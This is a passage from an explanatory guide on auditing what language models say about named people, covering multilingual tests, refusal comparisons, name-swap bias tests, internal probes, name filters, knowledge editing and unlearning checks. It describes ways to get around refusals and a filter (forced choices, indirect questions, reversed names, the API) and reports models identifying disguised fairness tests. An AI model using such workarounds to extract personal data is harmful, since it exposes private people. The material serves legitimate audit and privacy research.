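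Research on biographies has mostly used well-known people. *Multi-FAct* (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on biographies in nine languages, taking the names from Wikipedia links or having GPT-4 transliterate them. Native speakers who checked a sample found almost all of the names correct, but a correct version is much less likely for a private person whose name has no established spelling in the other script. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) compared Wikipedia summaries of 485 notable people and found that the English edition supported much less of what the other editions contained. An auditor who checks German answers only against English sources could therefore mark true claims as false.

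### Refusals that depend on the language

A model may answer a question about someone in one language and refuse in another. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese. The study also counted it as a refusal when a model said it did not know the person, so some of these refusals may reflect a real lack of knowledge.

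Some models avoid a question without openly refusing. When asked about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, GigaChat changed the subject. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of four Chinese models' political answers in Chinese were evasive or only partly helpful, compared with 2% in English. Counting only open refusals would make these models look more forthcoming in Chinese than they are.

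These studies concern politics, and different rules may apply to questions about private people. In each language, the auditor should count answers, admissions of ignorance, refusals, changes of subject and error messages separately. If a model usually refuses in Russian, the auditor should record the property as untested in Russian, even if the English answers look harmless.

### A procedure

1. Choose the languages. Include English and those of the places where the person has lived, worked or appeared in the news. Add any language that people likely to look them up would use. For Holmen, this means at least Norwegian and English.
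2. Collect real spellings of the name from passports, local newspapers and the person's own accounts. For public figures, a dataset called ParaNames contains about 140 million names in more than 400 languages.
3. Have a native speaker write the questions from a list of what each one should find out. Machine translation is acceptable for a first draft, but it may translate the name itself and turn a Mr Schwarz into Mr Black. Legal terms need particular care. Norwegian separates "siktet" (formally charged by the police), "tiltalt" (indicted) and "dømt" (convicted), and a translation can easily blur the first two.
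4. Have someone who hasn't seen the original list translate the questions back into English. This catches changes of meaning, but not stiff wording, so the native speaker should also read the final version aloud.
5. Ask each question about ten times per language, in new sessions, and do the same with a control name from the same country. If the name normally appears in another script, repeat the important questions with that spelling. When Goldman and colleagues named the original language and gave the article's title in that language, the share of facts that carried over rose from 62% to 76%.
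6. Save the answers in the original language before translating them. German can mark a claim as hearsay through the verb alone, so "sie habe Geld gestohlen" means that she allegedly stole money. A careless translation turns this into an accusation.
7. Match the values by what they refer to. Wikidata gives each city and many organisations a number that is the same in every language, which is more reliable than comparing spellings. A speaker of the language should check every serious claim.

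If the developer later corrects a claim, the auditor will have to repeat these questions, because a correction made in one language may not reach the others.

### What it costs

With 50 properties, three languages and ten answers per question, the auditor needs 1,500 requests for Jane Doe and another 1,500 for a control name. Collecting 300 answers to open questions per language for each name adds 1,800. The total is 4,800 requests, and every further language adds 1,600. Companies usually charge by the token, and text in some scripts takes more tokens. Qwen's software split Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens as Latin ones.

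The requests cost much less than paying someone who can read the answers. To save that reader's time, the auditor can start with 60 open answers in a new language and continue to 300 only if those 60 contain claims that did not appear in the other languages, though this may miss rarer claims.

Existing tools for auditing a named person don't test other languages and scripts. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their 50-property tool uses only English sentences and Latin script, which limits its validity for many users. ProPILE and WikiMem also use English sentences. Translating the 50-property tool's sentences would not be enough, because it shortens each true answer to its first two characters. In Chinese, "Berlin" is two characters long, so the question would contain the whole answer. Running the tool's method in three languages would also take 15,750 requests for Jane Doe alone. If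 the tool finds nothing alarming about her in English, she still doesn't know what her neighbours in Stuttgart would read in German.

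## Indirect questions, refusals and evidence from inside the model

A chatbot may also decline to answer, whatever language the auditor uses. If an auditor asks about Jane Doe's health and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss private individuals, the model may have learned nothing about her, or it may have learned something that its training stops it from repeating. The refusal looks much the same in both cases. The auditor has to compare it with the model's replies about other people, ask about the claim indirectly or, with access to the weights, examine what happens inside the model.

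### Why models refuse

Developers train models to refuse for at least two reasons. One is to reduce invented answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) quotes Google's report that adding examples of refusals to the training data made its Gemma 2 models more factual. The other is to prevent harm, including harm to privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Protect people's privacy" among the rules for its models. A company can also block a name with an output filter, in which case the refusal is no evidence of what the model has learned.

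A model's stated reason for refusing is only a weak clue to the real one. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched questions. Each set had one question that nobody could answer, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number, a similar question about a real but sensitive target, and two harmless versions that a model should answer. In small open models, both kinds of refusal shifted the internal calculations in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. They differed clearly only in the last layers, where refusals due to ignorance were associated with words like "presently" and refusals of sensitive requests with words like "legal" and "privacy".

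Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. When they strengthened the part of the model's internal signal specific to one type of refusal, the stated reason changed. But they kept only questions on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, so refusals in ordinary use are probably harder to classify.

### Comparing refusals with those for invented people

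Refusal rates mean little without a comparison on the same system. In one factual test in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama model refused 62.9% of the questions and a Qwen model refused 1.7%. A refusal to answer a question about Jane Doe would therefore be unremarkable from the Llama model but worth investigating from the Qwen model.

The auditor can ask the model the same questions about Jane Doe and 19 control names that suggest the same sex, age and country. If there is nothing special about her name, it will have the highest refusal rate of the 20 at most one time in 20. With 99 control names, the chance falls to at most one in 100.

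| Refusals for Jane Doe, compared with control names | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Fewer | The model recognises her name, or confuses her with a namesake |
| About the same | The model does not recognise her, or it refuses this question about anyone |
| More | The model applies a privacy rule to people it recognises, or the company blocks the name |

Similar refusal rates can also hide a difference, because the model may refuse for the control names because it lacks information and for Jane Doe because the information is sensitive. The auditor can check for this by asking harmless questions as well as sensitive ones. If the model refuses to name a medical condition for nearly everyone, but gives an occupation in 15 of 20 tries for Jane Doe and 3 of 20 for the average control name, it probably recognises her name and could be withholding something about her health. But it may have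 learned only her job, and refusals alone cannot show that it has learned a diagnosis.

A forced choice can get around some refusals. The auditor asks which of Stuttgart, Leipzig, Bremen and Dortmund is most likely to be Jane Doe's home city, and tells the model to pick one. Forty tries are a reasonable start, with each city appearing ten times in each position. If the model picks Stuttgart 26 times for her and never more than 15 times for any control name, it has probably connected her with Stuttgart or with something that suggests it.

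The order matters because models tend to favour whatever comes first. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. Being first on the list raised applicants by an average of 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race the study measured.

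Forced choices can also create claims the model would not otherwise make. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what some of these ranking tasks were for. When choosing from a list, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised fairness tests, but also for 74% of similar tasks that compared no racial groups. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. As with WikiMem's ranking, the options in a question about an accusation should include "no crime", and the report should list forced answers separately from claims the model made without being given options.

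Some people try to overcome refusals with adversarial prompts, which disguise a request or pressure the model to comply. Pressure also makes models guess more, as Wang and Song found when they promised their models a bonus for definite answers. Auditors seldom need such prompts. Those who use them should follow the provider's rules for security testing and try the same prompts with control names. They should also report the results separately, because the results show what a determined person could extract rather than what an ordinary user would read.

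### Reverse questions

Most audit questions start with the name, but a reverse question starts with a claim and asks for the name, as in "Who was convicted of murdering two boys in Trondheim in December 2020?" It shows whether a model would name Holmen to someone who had never heard of him. It can also avoid a refusal that his name would trigger.

Models have traditionally been bad at naming a person from a description when their training text put the name first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name and description always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that supplied the description. When the name came first, the model never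 gave the right name from the description, and assigned it no higher a probability than a random name from the same data.

They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Privacy training may have made GPT-4 less likely to discuss the less famous parents, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

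Newer models do much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text that came before it in the article. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reverse ones. Reasoning raised these figures to about 95% and 93%. When the models picked the answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

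These results are less reassuring for private people. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Even the obscure facts came from Wikipedia, so a schoolteacher's details will usually be harder to retrieve.

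The auditor should test the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that models still store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries, even after training that reduces the reversal curse. A model that fails to name Holmen when asked about the murder may still describe him as a murderer when asked about him by name.

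The question contains no name to replace with a control name, so the auditor can change details such as the city instead. If the model names Holmen for Trondheim but not for Bergen or Stavanger, it has connected him with this particular story. If it names him for all three, it may connect him with child murders in Norway more generally. The question should also allow that the crime may never have happened, since otherwise the model may name another innocent person.

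### Questions that need the fact as a middle step

If a model refuses to answer where Jane Doe lives, the auditor could ask which river runs through her home city. "The Neckar" would point to Stuttgart, though also to Heidelberg and a few other places. To test whether the model links her to a conviction, the auditor could ask whether she would pass a criminal record check, which does not assume that she has a record. If the model answers that she would probably fail, but does not answer this way for any of the control names, it may associate her with a crime.

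Only a correct answer can be informative, because models often fail to combine two facts they have learned. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models answered two questions correctly on their own but got the combined question wrong. Sometimes the model had retrieved the middle fact internally, but its later layers did not use it.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a very simple version. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the other three. Models with up to 8 billion weights, answering without written reasoning, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the largest reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Larger models may well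 do better.

Written reasoning splits the problem into two ordinary questions, so the auditor should run these tests with reasoning on. If the product displays the reasoning, Stuttgart may appear in it. The auditor should also ask which river runs through Stuttgart, because if the model gets that wrong, its answer about Jane Doe's city can't be used as evidence.

### Swapping the name in a task

An association can affect how a model treats someone even if the model never states it. A landlord might ask a chatbot to rate Jane Doe's rental application, or an employer might ask it to draft a reference letter for her. If the results are worse with her name than with another name on the same documents, her name caused the difference.

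Researchers have mostly used this method to look for discrimination against groups. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for advice on situations such as buying a used bicycle from a named person or making them a job offer. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. Names associated with Black women got the worst results overall. Including a relevant number in the prompt, such as the bicycle's estimated value, removed the differences in most situations, while descriptive details sometimes made them larger.

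More recent results are mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to their five models and made 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. They found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons, but could not rule out small effects. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, did find preferences when they asked six models that run on a user's own computer to choose between two first names to complete a sentence. The choices depended on the names' associations with sex, age, popularity and race, in that order of importance, and varied widely from sentence to sentence.

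For Jane Doe, these group effects are a nuisance. If a model rates her below "John Smith", it may be reacting to a woman's name and have learned nothing about her. The following design separates the two:

1. Write a set of different rental applications, with varied incomes, jobs and references. Include some with few details, because a full set of figures may hide an effect of the name. Leave out anything about the claim under investigation.
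2. Choose 19 control names that match hers in sex, ethnicity, likely age and how common they are. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, included a similar swap, changing "Keisha" to "Aaliyah" to keep both sex and race the same.
3. Send every application with every name, each in a new session, and ask for a rating from 1 to 10.
4. For each application, subtract the average rating for the control names from Jane Doe's rating, then average these differences.
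5. Repeat the calculation for each control name as if it were hers. Any name may score slightly above or below average for reasons unrelated to a real person. If hers has the lowest average of the 20, that would happen by chance only one time in 20.
6. If her name does stand out, try her first name with other surnames, and her surname with other first names. Wang and Song found that sharing only half of a celebrity's name had no effect, so an effect that needs the full name probably concerns a particular person. That person could still be a namesake.

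The auditor should show the model applications that differ in one detail in separate sessions, not side by side. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them side by side, the models ranked the applicants equally every time, whether the difference was race or a hobby, and usually identified the task as a fairness test.

Every name must also be paired with the same set of applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, a change of wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white ones. But the two groups had received different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points once the researchers corrected for this.

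The number of applications depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. Each application gives one pair, made up of Jane Doe's rating and the comparison rating. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² = 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. A trial with 20 or 30 applications gives a rough value for σ. The table assumes that it is 1 point.

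| Average difference to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 32 |
| 0.2 points | 196 |
| 0.1 points | 784 |

The celebrity names in Wang and Song's test changed ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so 200 applications are a sensible target. With 20 names, that is 4,000 requests. The auditor can first run 200 pairs with Jane Doe's name and a varying control name, and pay for the full comparison only if a difference appears.

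The formula also works for yes-or-no decisions. A pair counts as 1 if the model rejects only Jane Doe, −1 if it rejects only the control name, and 0 if it treats them alike. If the model rejects only her in 10% of pairs and only the control name in 5%, the auditor needs about 460 pairs to detect the difference.

Reference letters take more work because someone has to score them. The auditor should first replace every name with "the candidate" so the scorer cannot tell whose letter it is, and then count specific items such as praise for honesty or hints of a dismissal. Letters can show the reason for a difference, whereas a low rating does not show whether the model associates Jane Doe with unpaid rent, a conviction or a namesake's bankruptcy.

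### Signs that a model recognises a name

Someone with a model's weights can look directly for signs that it recognizes a name. Ferrando and colleagues studied two Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which are small added networks that break a model's internal numbers down into many separate features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features that were active for one group but not the other.

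The researchers found features that distinguished known from unknown names across all four categories. A "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan", and an "unknown" feature for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". To test whether these features affected the answers, the researchers changed their strength in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

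The "known" and "unknown" features could help explain a refusal. If the model refuses to discuss Jane Doe while its "unknown" feature is active, the cause is probably a lack of information about her. If the "known" feature is active instead, a privacy rule is more likely. But the researchers left out names for which the model got only one fact right, and many private people may fall into that middle group. A name can also seem familiar because of a namesake. An auditor would need to check the features on control names and on private people who are certain to appear in the training data.

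### Predicting how much a model knows

KEEN, short for Knowledge Estimation of Entities, gives a score instead of a yes or no. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, put a name into the sentence "This document describes [name]" and read the model's internal numbers at the end of the name, about three quarters of the way through its layers. A simple formula turns these numbers, z, into a prediction of the share of questions about the subject that the model will answer correctly:

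predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 (not the standard deviation above), and θ is a list of importance weights. Gottesman and Geva measured the model's accuracy on a set of subjects, using about five questions for each, fitted θ to those results, and then tested the formula on other subjects.

KEEN's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for predictions based on visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained, and KEEN tended to overestimate accuracy for subjects the models knew little about. A middling score for a private person could therefore mean very little unless control names score much lower.

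The score also doesn't show which particular facts a model knows. In Gottesman and Geva's example, a prediction that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon doesn't show that the model can't name his military academy. Jane Doe could get a low score from a model that has learned only one fact about her, even if that fact is her diagnosis.

### Facts a model has encoded but rarely produces

A model may internally rank the right answer above every wrong one yet almost never give it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers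 for a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

Knowledge was measured as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scored higher. By this measure, the probe's scores captured an average of 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the model's output probabilities, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

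For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, and about 1% to "Volvo". Gemma never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked it first.

An auditor who collects 300 answers without seeing a claim can't rule out that the model has encoded it. The claim may matter little in practice if users never see it, but a different question could bring it out. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning alone recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models designed for reasoning could not otherwise recall reliably.

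### Why this does not produce a list of claims

Even with OpenAI's weights, a regulator could not simply extract a list of everything ChatGPT associates with Holmen. Ferrando and colleagues' features indicate only whether a model recognises a name, and KEEN gives only a single number. Gekhman and colleagues' probe comes closest to revealing particular claims, but someone has to propose the answers first, so an investigator would have to suspect the murder story already to find it this way.

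Even when the candidates included the correct answer, the probe ranked it first for only 32% of questions on average. It learned from about 2,000 other questions on the same four subjects, so an investigator would have to check many people's records before training a probe for criminal convictions. Because training rewards true answers, the probe may also give a low score to a false claim that the model makes consistently, which is the kind Holmen most needs to find.

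Internal evidence is more useful for deciding where to look. A regulator could compare the model's internal activity on Holmen's name with its activity on a few hundred invented Norwegian names, and question the model more thoroughly if his stood out. The regulator would still need those questions to find out what the model claims about him, and OpenAI would have to run the internal tests or let the regulator do so.

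## Checking that a correction or deletion worked

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot often claims a Stuttgart hospital dismissed Jane Doe, although she never worked there, and the developer agrees to fix this. The developer can filter the claim out of the chatbot's answers, edit the model's weights, train the model to forget the claim, or train a new model without the text that caused it. A few weeks later, the developer tells her the problem is solved. She can't see which remedy it used, but each tends to affect the chatbot's answers differently.

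| Remedy | What it changes | What an auditor may see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A check outside the model blocks or rewrites answers | Errors or stock phrases in the chat product, while the API or a misspelt name still produces the claim |
| Knowledge edit | A few of the model's weights | The new value in direct answers, the old one in indirect questions or other languages |
| Unlearning | Many weights, through further training | Refusals, vague answers or new inventions, and worse answers about related people |
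| Retraining | All the weights, through training on different data | Changes in many unrelated answers; the claim may survive if the model had inferred or guessed it |

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it had to write the name "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

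Some of these men had complained about ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2023), its output had listed Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers say he reported the bribes. Turley, a law professor, said its output had mentioned sexual harassment accusations against him that apparently do not exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. But Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked for a block, and nobody outside OpenAI seemed to know why Faber was on the list.

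The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that OpenAI said a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The company lifted the block within days. It would not comment on individual cases, saying only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

A block like this is easy to detect. The technology news site 404 Media found that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended it, which suggests that the filter checked the answer too, since the prompt contained the name only in reverse. According to the programmer Willison's (2024) summary of the reporting, the API was unaffected. An auditor who gets an error in the chat product should therefore put the same question to the API. If the API still produces the claim about Jane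 Doe's dismissal, the developer has hidden the claim without removing it, and other companies' products that use the API may still show it.

Asking the chatbot about the filter doesn't help. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to give Mayer's name, ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name.

Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it, and it can reveal who has complained. Once users had found the six names, they quickly worked out a likely reason for most of them. CNIL warns that a blacklist can let people identify those on it. It prefers general rules that detect personal data in the output and replace it with pseudonyms, at least in products not meant to provide such data. It accepts filters as a response to a request only if the company shows that they work and that users can't get around them.

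To test how much a name filter blocks, the auditor can ask about Jane Doe using a misspelling of her name, her initials, her maiden name, or a description such as "the teacher from Stuttgart who lost her hospital job". If only her exact name produces an error and the model still mentions her dismissal in response to the other versions, the filter does little more than match the exact spelling of her name.

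### Filters that miss unusual names

The general rules that CNIL prefers depend on software recognising a name as a name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, using over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as "Albanir", a rare Brazilian name that resembles "Albania". The researchers put the names into two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing and asked 12 models to pick out the personal information.

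GPT-5 found 72% of these names, compared with 97% of common American first names. It found only 12% of the names that resembled minerals. GPT-5-mini found 86% overall, and later generations of models generally found more than earlier ones, so current models may miss fewer. The texts were also deliberately ambiguous, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of these names. A chatbot's answer about someone's career would usually make it much clearer that the name belongs to a person.

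Ordinary instructions can make the problem worse. Pham and colleagues also ran simulated conversations through the prompts of Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises conversations and is supposed to leave out names. On average, 3.9% of the summaries contained the ambiguous name. When the user's message asked the chatbot to keep the name intact even if it looked like a typo, this rose to 18.2%. Someone with an unusual name should therefore repeat a few questions, asking the model to keep the name exactly as spelled.

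### How a knowledge edit works

A knowledge edit tries to replace the association in the model's weights, which a filter leaves in place. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal numbers as it predicted "Seattle". They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the tower's name, which usually spoiled the answer. They then restored the original numbers at one position and layer at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 statements, restoring the middle layers' numbers at the last token of the subject's name had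 a strong effect.

ROME treats part of one of these layers as a lookup table. The table is a matrix of weights, W, which turns a key (a list of numbers that identifies the subject) into a value (a list of numbers for what the model recalls about it). Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Put the name after about 50 short random texts, run each through the model, and average the numbers that reach W at the name's last token. The average is k\*.
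2. **Find the new value.** Search for a list of numbers, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that point. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. **Change the weights** so that the key returns the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

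C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to change other stored facts as little as possible. Multiplying the new matrix by the key gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the new matrix returns exactly the new value for this subject. In 2023, MEMIT extended the method to many facts at once.

Someone who has the weights may be able to detect such an edit. The matrix that ROME adds has a very simple structure, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the pattern it leaves to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed. A regulator could use this to check whether a developer made the edit it describes. Jane Doe has only the chat product, so she has to judge from the answers.

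### The three standard checks

Researchers usually check an edit by asking the model about the edited statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. In Meng and colleagues' test of 10,000 such sets, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited statements after editing with ROME, up from 22.2% before.

The check on unrelated facts means little without a baseline, because GPT-2 XL got only 24.2% of those right before any editing. Newer models have a similar problem. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that on one standard dataset, an unedited Llama 3 model scored 35.7% on one measure for about half of the questions and 0% for the rest. An auditor who tests the model only after the correction could blame the correction for mistakes the model was already making.

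An edit can also score well on all three checks and still fail in real use, because the tests are much easier. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how these tests usually work. In one example, the edit is meant to teach a model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. During the test, the software supplies each correct token before the model predicts the next one. Even if the model starts with the wrong first name, the software gives it "Horacio" and checks whether it continues with "Coppola". The software also cuts off the answer at the length of the correct one, so nobody sees what the model would have written next.

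Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on questions the models had originally got wrong. In the usual test, success rates averaged about 96%. When a Llama 2 chat model answered freely and another model judged the whole answer, the average was 38.5%. ROME did better than most, but its score on Llama 3 8B still fell from 98.7% to 69.1% for the original questions and from 86.5% to 57.0% for reworded ones.

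Much of the drop came from letting the answers run on. When the software cut the answers off at the right length, 78.3% of ROME's edits to Llama 3 8B passed, but only 55.6% did when the model's output ran until it ended on its own. Some models repeated the right answer endlessly, and others added something wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one gave the expected "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The auditor has to read each answer to the end, because an edited model might correctly answer that Jane Doe is a teacher and then add that the hospital dismissed her in 2019.

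A company that corrects claims for one person will probably have to do it for many, and later edits can damage earlier ones. After 1,000 edits made one after another, the average success rate across methods was about 9%. Most of that average came from a simple fine-tuning method with a success rate of 40.5%, while ROME and MEMIT almost never produced the right answer. In a smaller trial, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, and the success rate for the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. Jane Doe's correction could therefore work in March and fail by June because of edits made for other people.

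These experiments used open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A developer with better methods and a larger model may get better results, but should show this with complete answers to ordinary questions rather than scores from the easier tests.

### Facts that should change with the edit

Correcting one fact often means that others should change too. If a model is edited to say that the footballer Lionel Messi has moved to a new team, its answers about the league he plays in and the country he lives in should also change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and introduces RippleEdits, a collection of 5,000 edits with six kinds of follow-up question.

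Suppose the developer edits the model so that Jane Doe works at a school in Esslingen instead of the hospital in Stuttgart. The six kinds of question might look like this:

| What the question tests | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Is Jane Doe on the school's staff? | Yes |
| Facts about the new value | In which town does Jane Doe work? | Esslingen |
| Facts reached through someone else | Where does John Doe's wife work? | The school |
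| Other forms of the name | Where does J. M. Doe work? | The school |
| Other true values | Does Jane Doe have a second job? | The same as before |
| Other properties | Where was Jane Doe born? | The same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the edited fact but often failed to update related facts. Larger models handled related facts better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. A company could do this in its chatbot's hidden instructions, but the correction would be missing from the API, as with a filter.

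MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues released at about the same time, focuses on questions that need several steps. If the model still associates Jane Doe with the hospital, it may answer "Stuttgart" when asked which city her employer is in, even if it doesn't name the hospital when asked who her employer is.

Some published scores on follow-up questions leave out edits that failed to change the main fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that do not write strictly from left to right, did this with 100 edits from RippleEdits. Between 18 and 99 cases remained, depending on the model and method. The paper warns against comparing these scores directly. If a company reports that 90% of related facts were right, the auditor should ask how many corrections it left out.

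An edit may also not carry over to other languages. ROME computes its key from the tokens of the subject's name, and a name written in Cyrillic has different tokens. The Cyrillic name may therefore produce a different key that still returns the old value. Even when the name is spelled the same in both languages, a correction may carry over no better than other facts do.

### Unlearning and the RWKU test

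Unlearning is further training that is supposed to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make text about the person less likely. Another method trains the model to answer questions about the person with "I do not know the answer."

Both methods need a specific target. Staufer points out that unlearning methods assume someone has already listed what the model should forget. The audit can provide that list for a named person.

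*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant public test. It covers 200 famous people and has 13,131 questions about facts that a model should forget, made up of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial ones. The adversarial questions include role play, multiple choice, reverse questions and questions in French, German and Spanish. Another 11,379 questions cover related facts that the model should keep. For example, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

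The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers removed one at a time. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply. For methods that change the model's weights, the figures come from the versions that adjusted all the weights.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Related facts to keep |
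|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Training to say "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, a modified form of gradient ascent | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| An instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

Training the model to say "I do not know" gives the most misleading result for an auditor. The score for direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score for completing sentences was still 72.7. The model had mainly learned not to answer questions, so an auditor who only asked questions would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten most of the facts. The auditor should therefore include unfinished sentences, such as "In 2019, Jane Doe lost her job at", and try the same sentence with control names.

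The instruction in the last row had the strongest effect on Llama 3, but it changed no weights, so the effect would disappear if the instruction were removed. The effect was much weaker on Phi-3, a smaller model.

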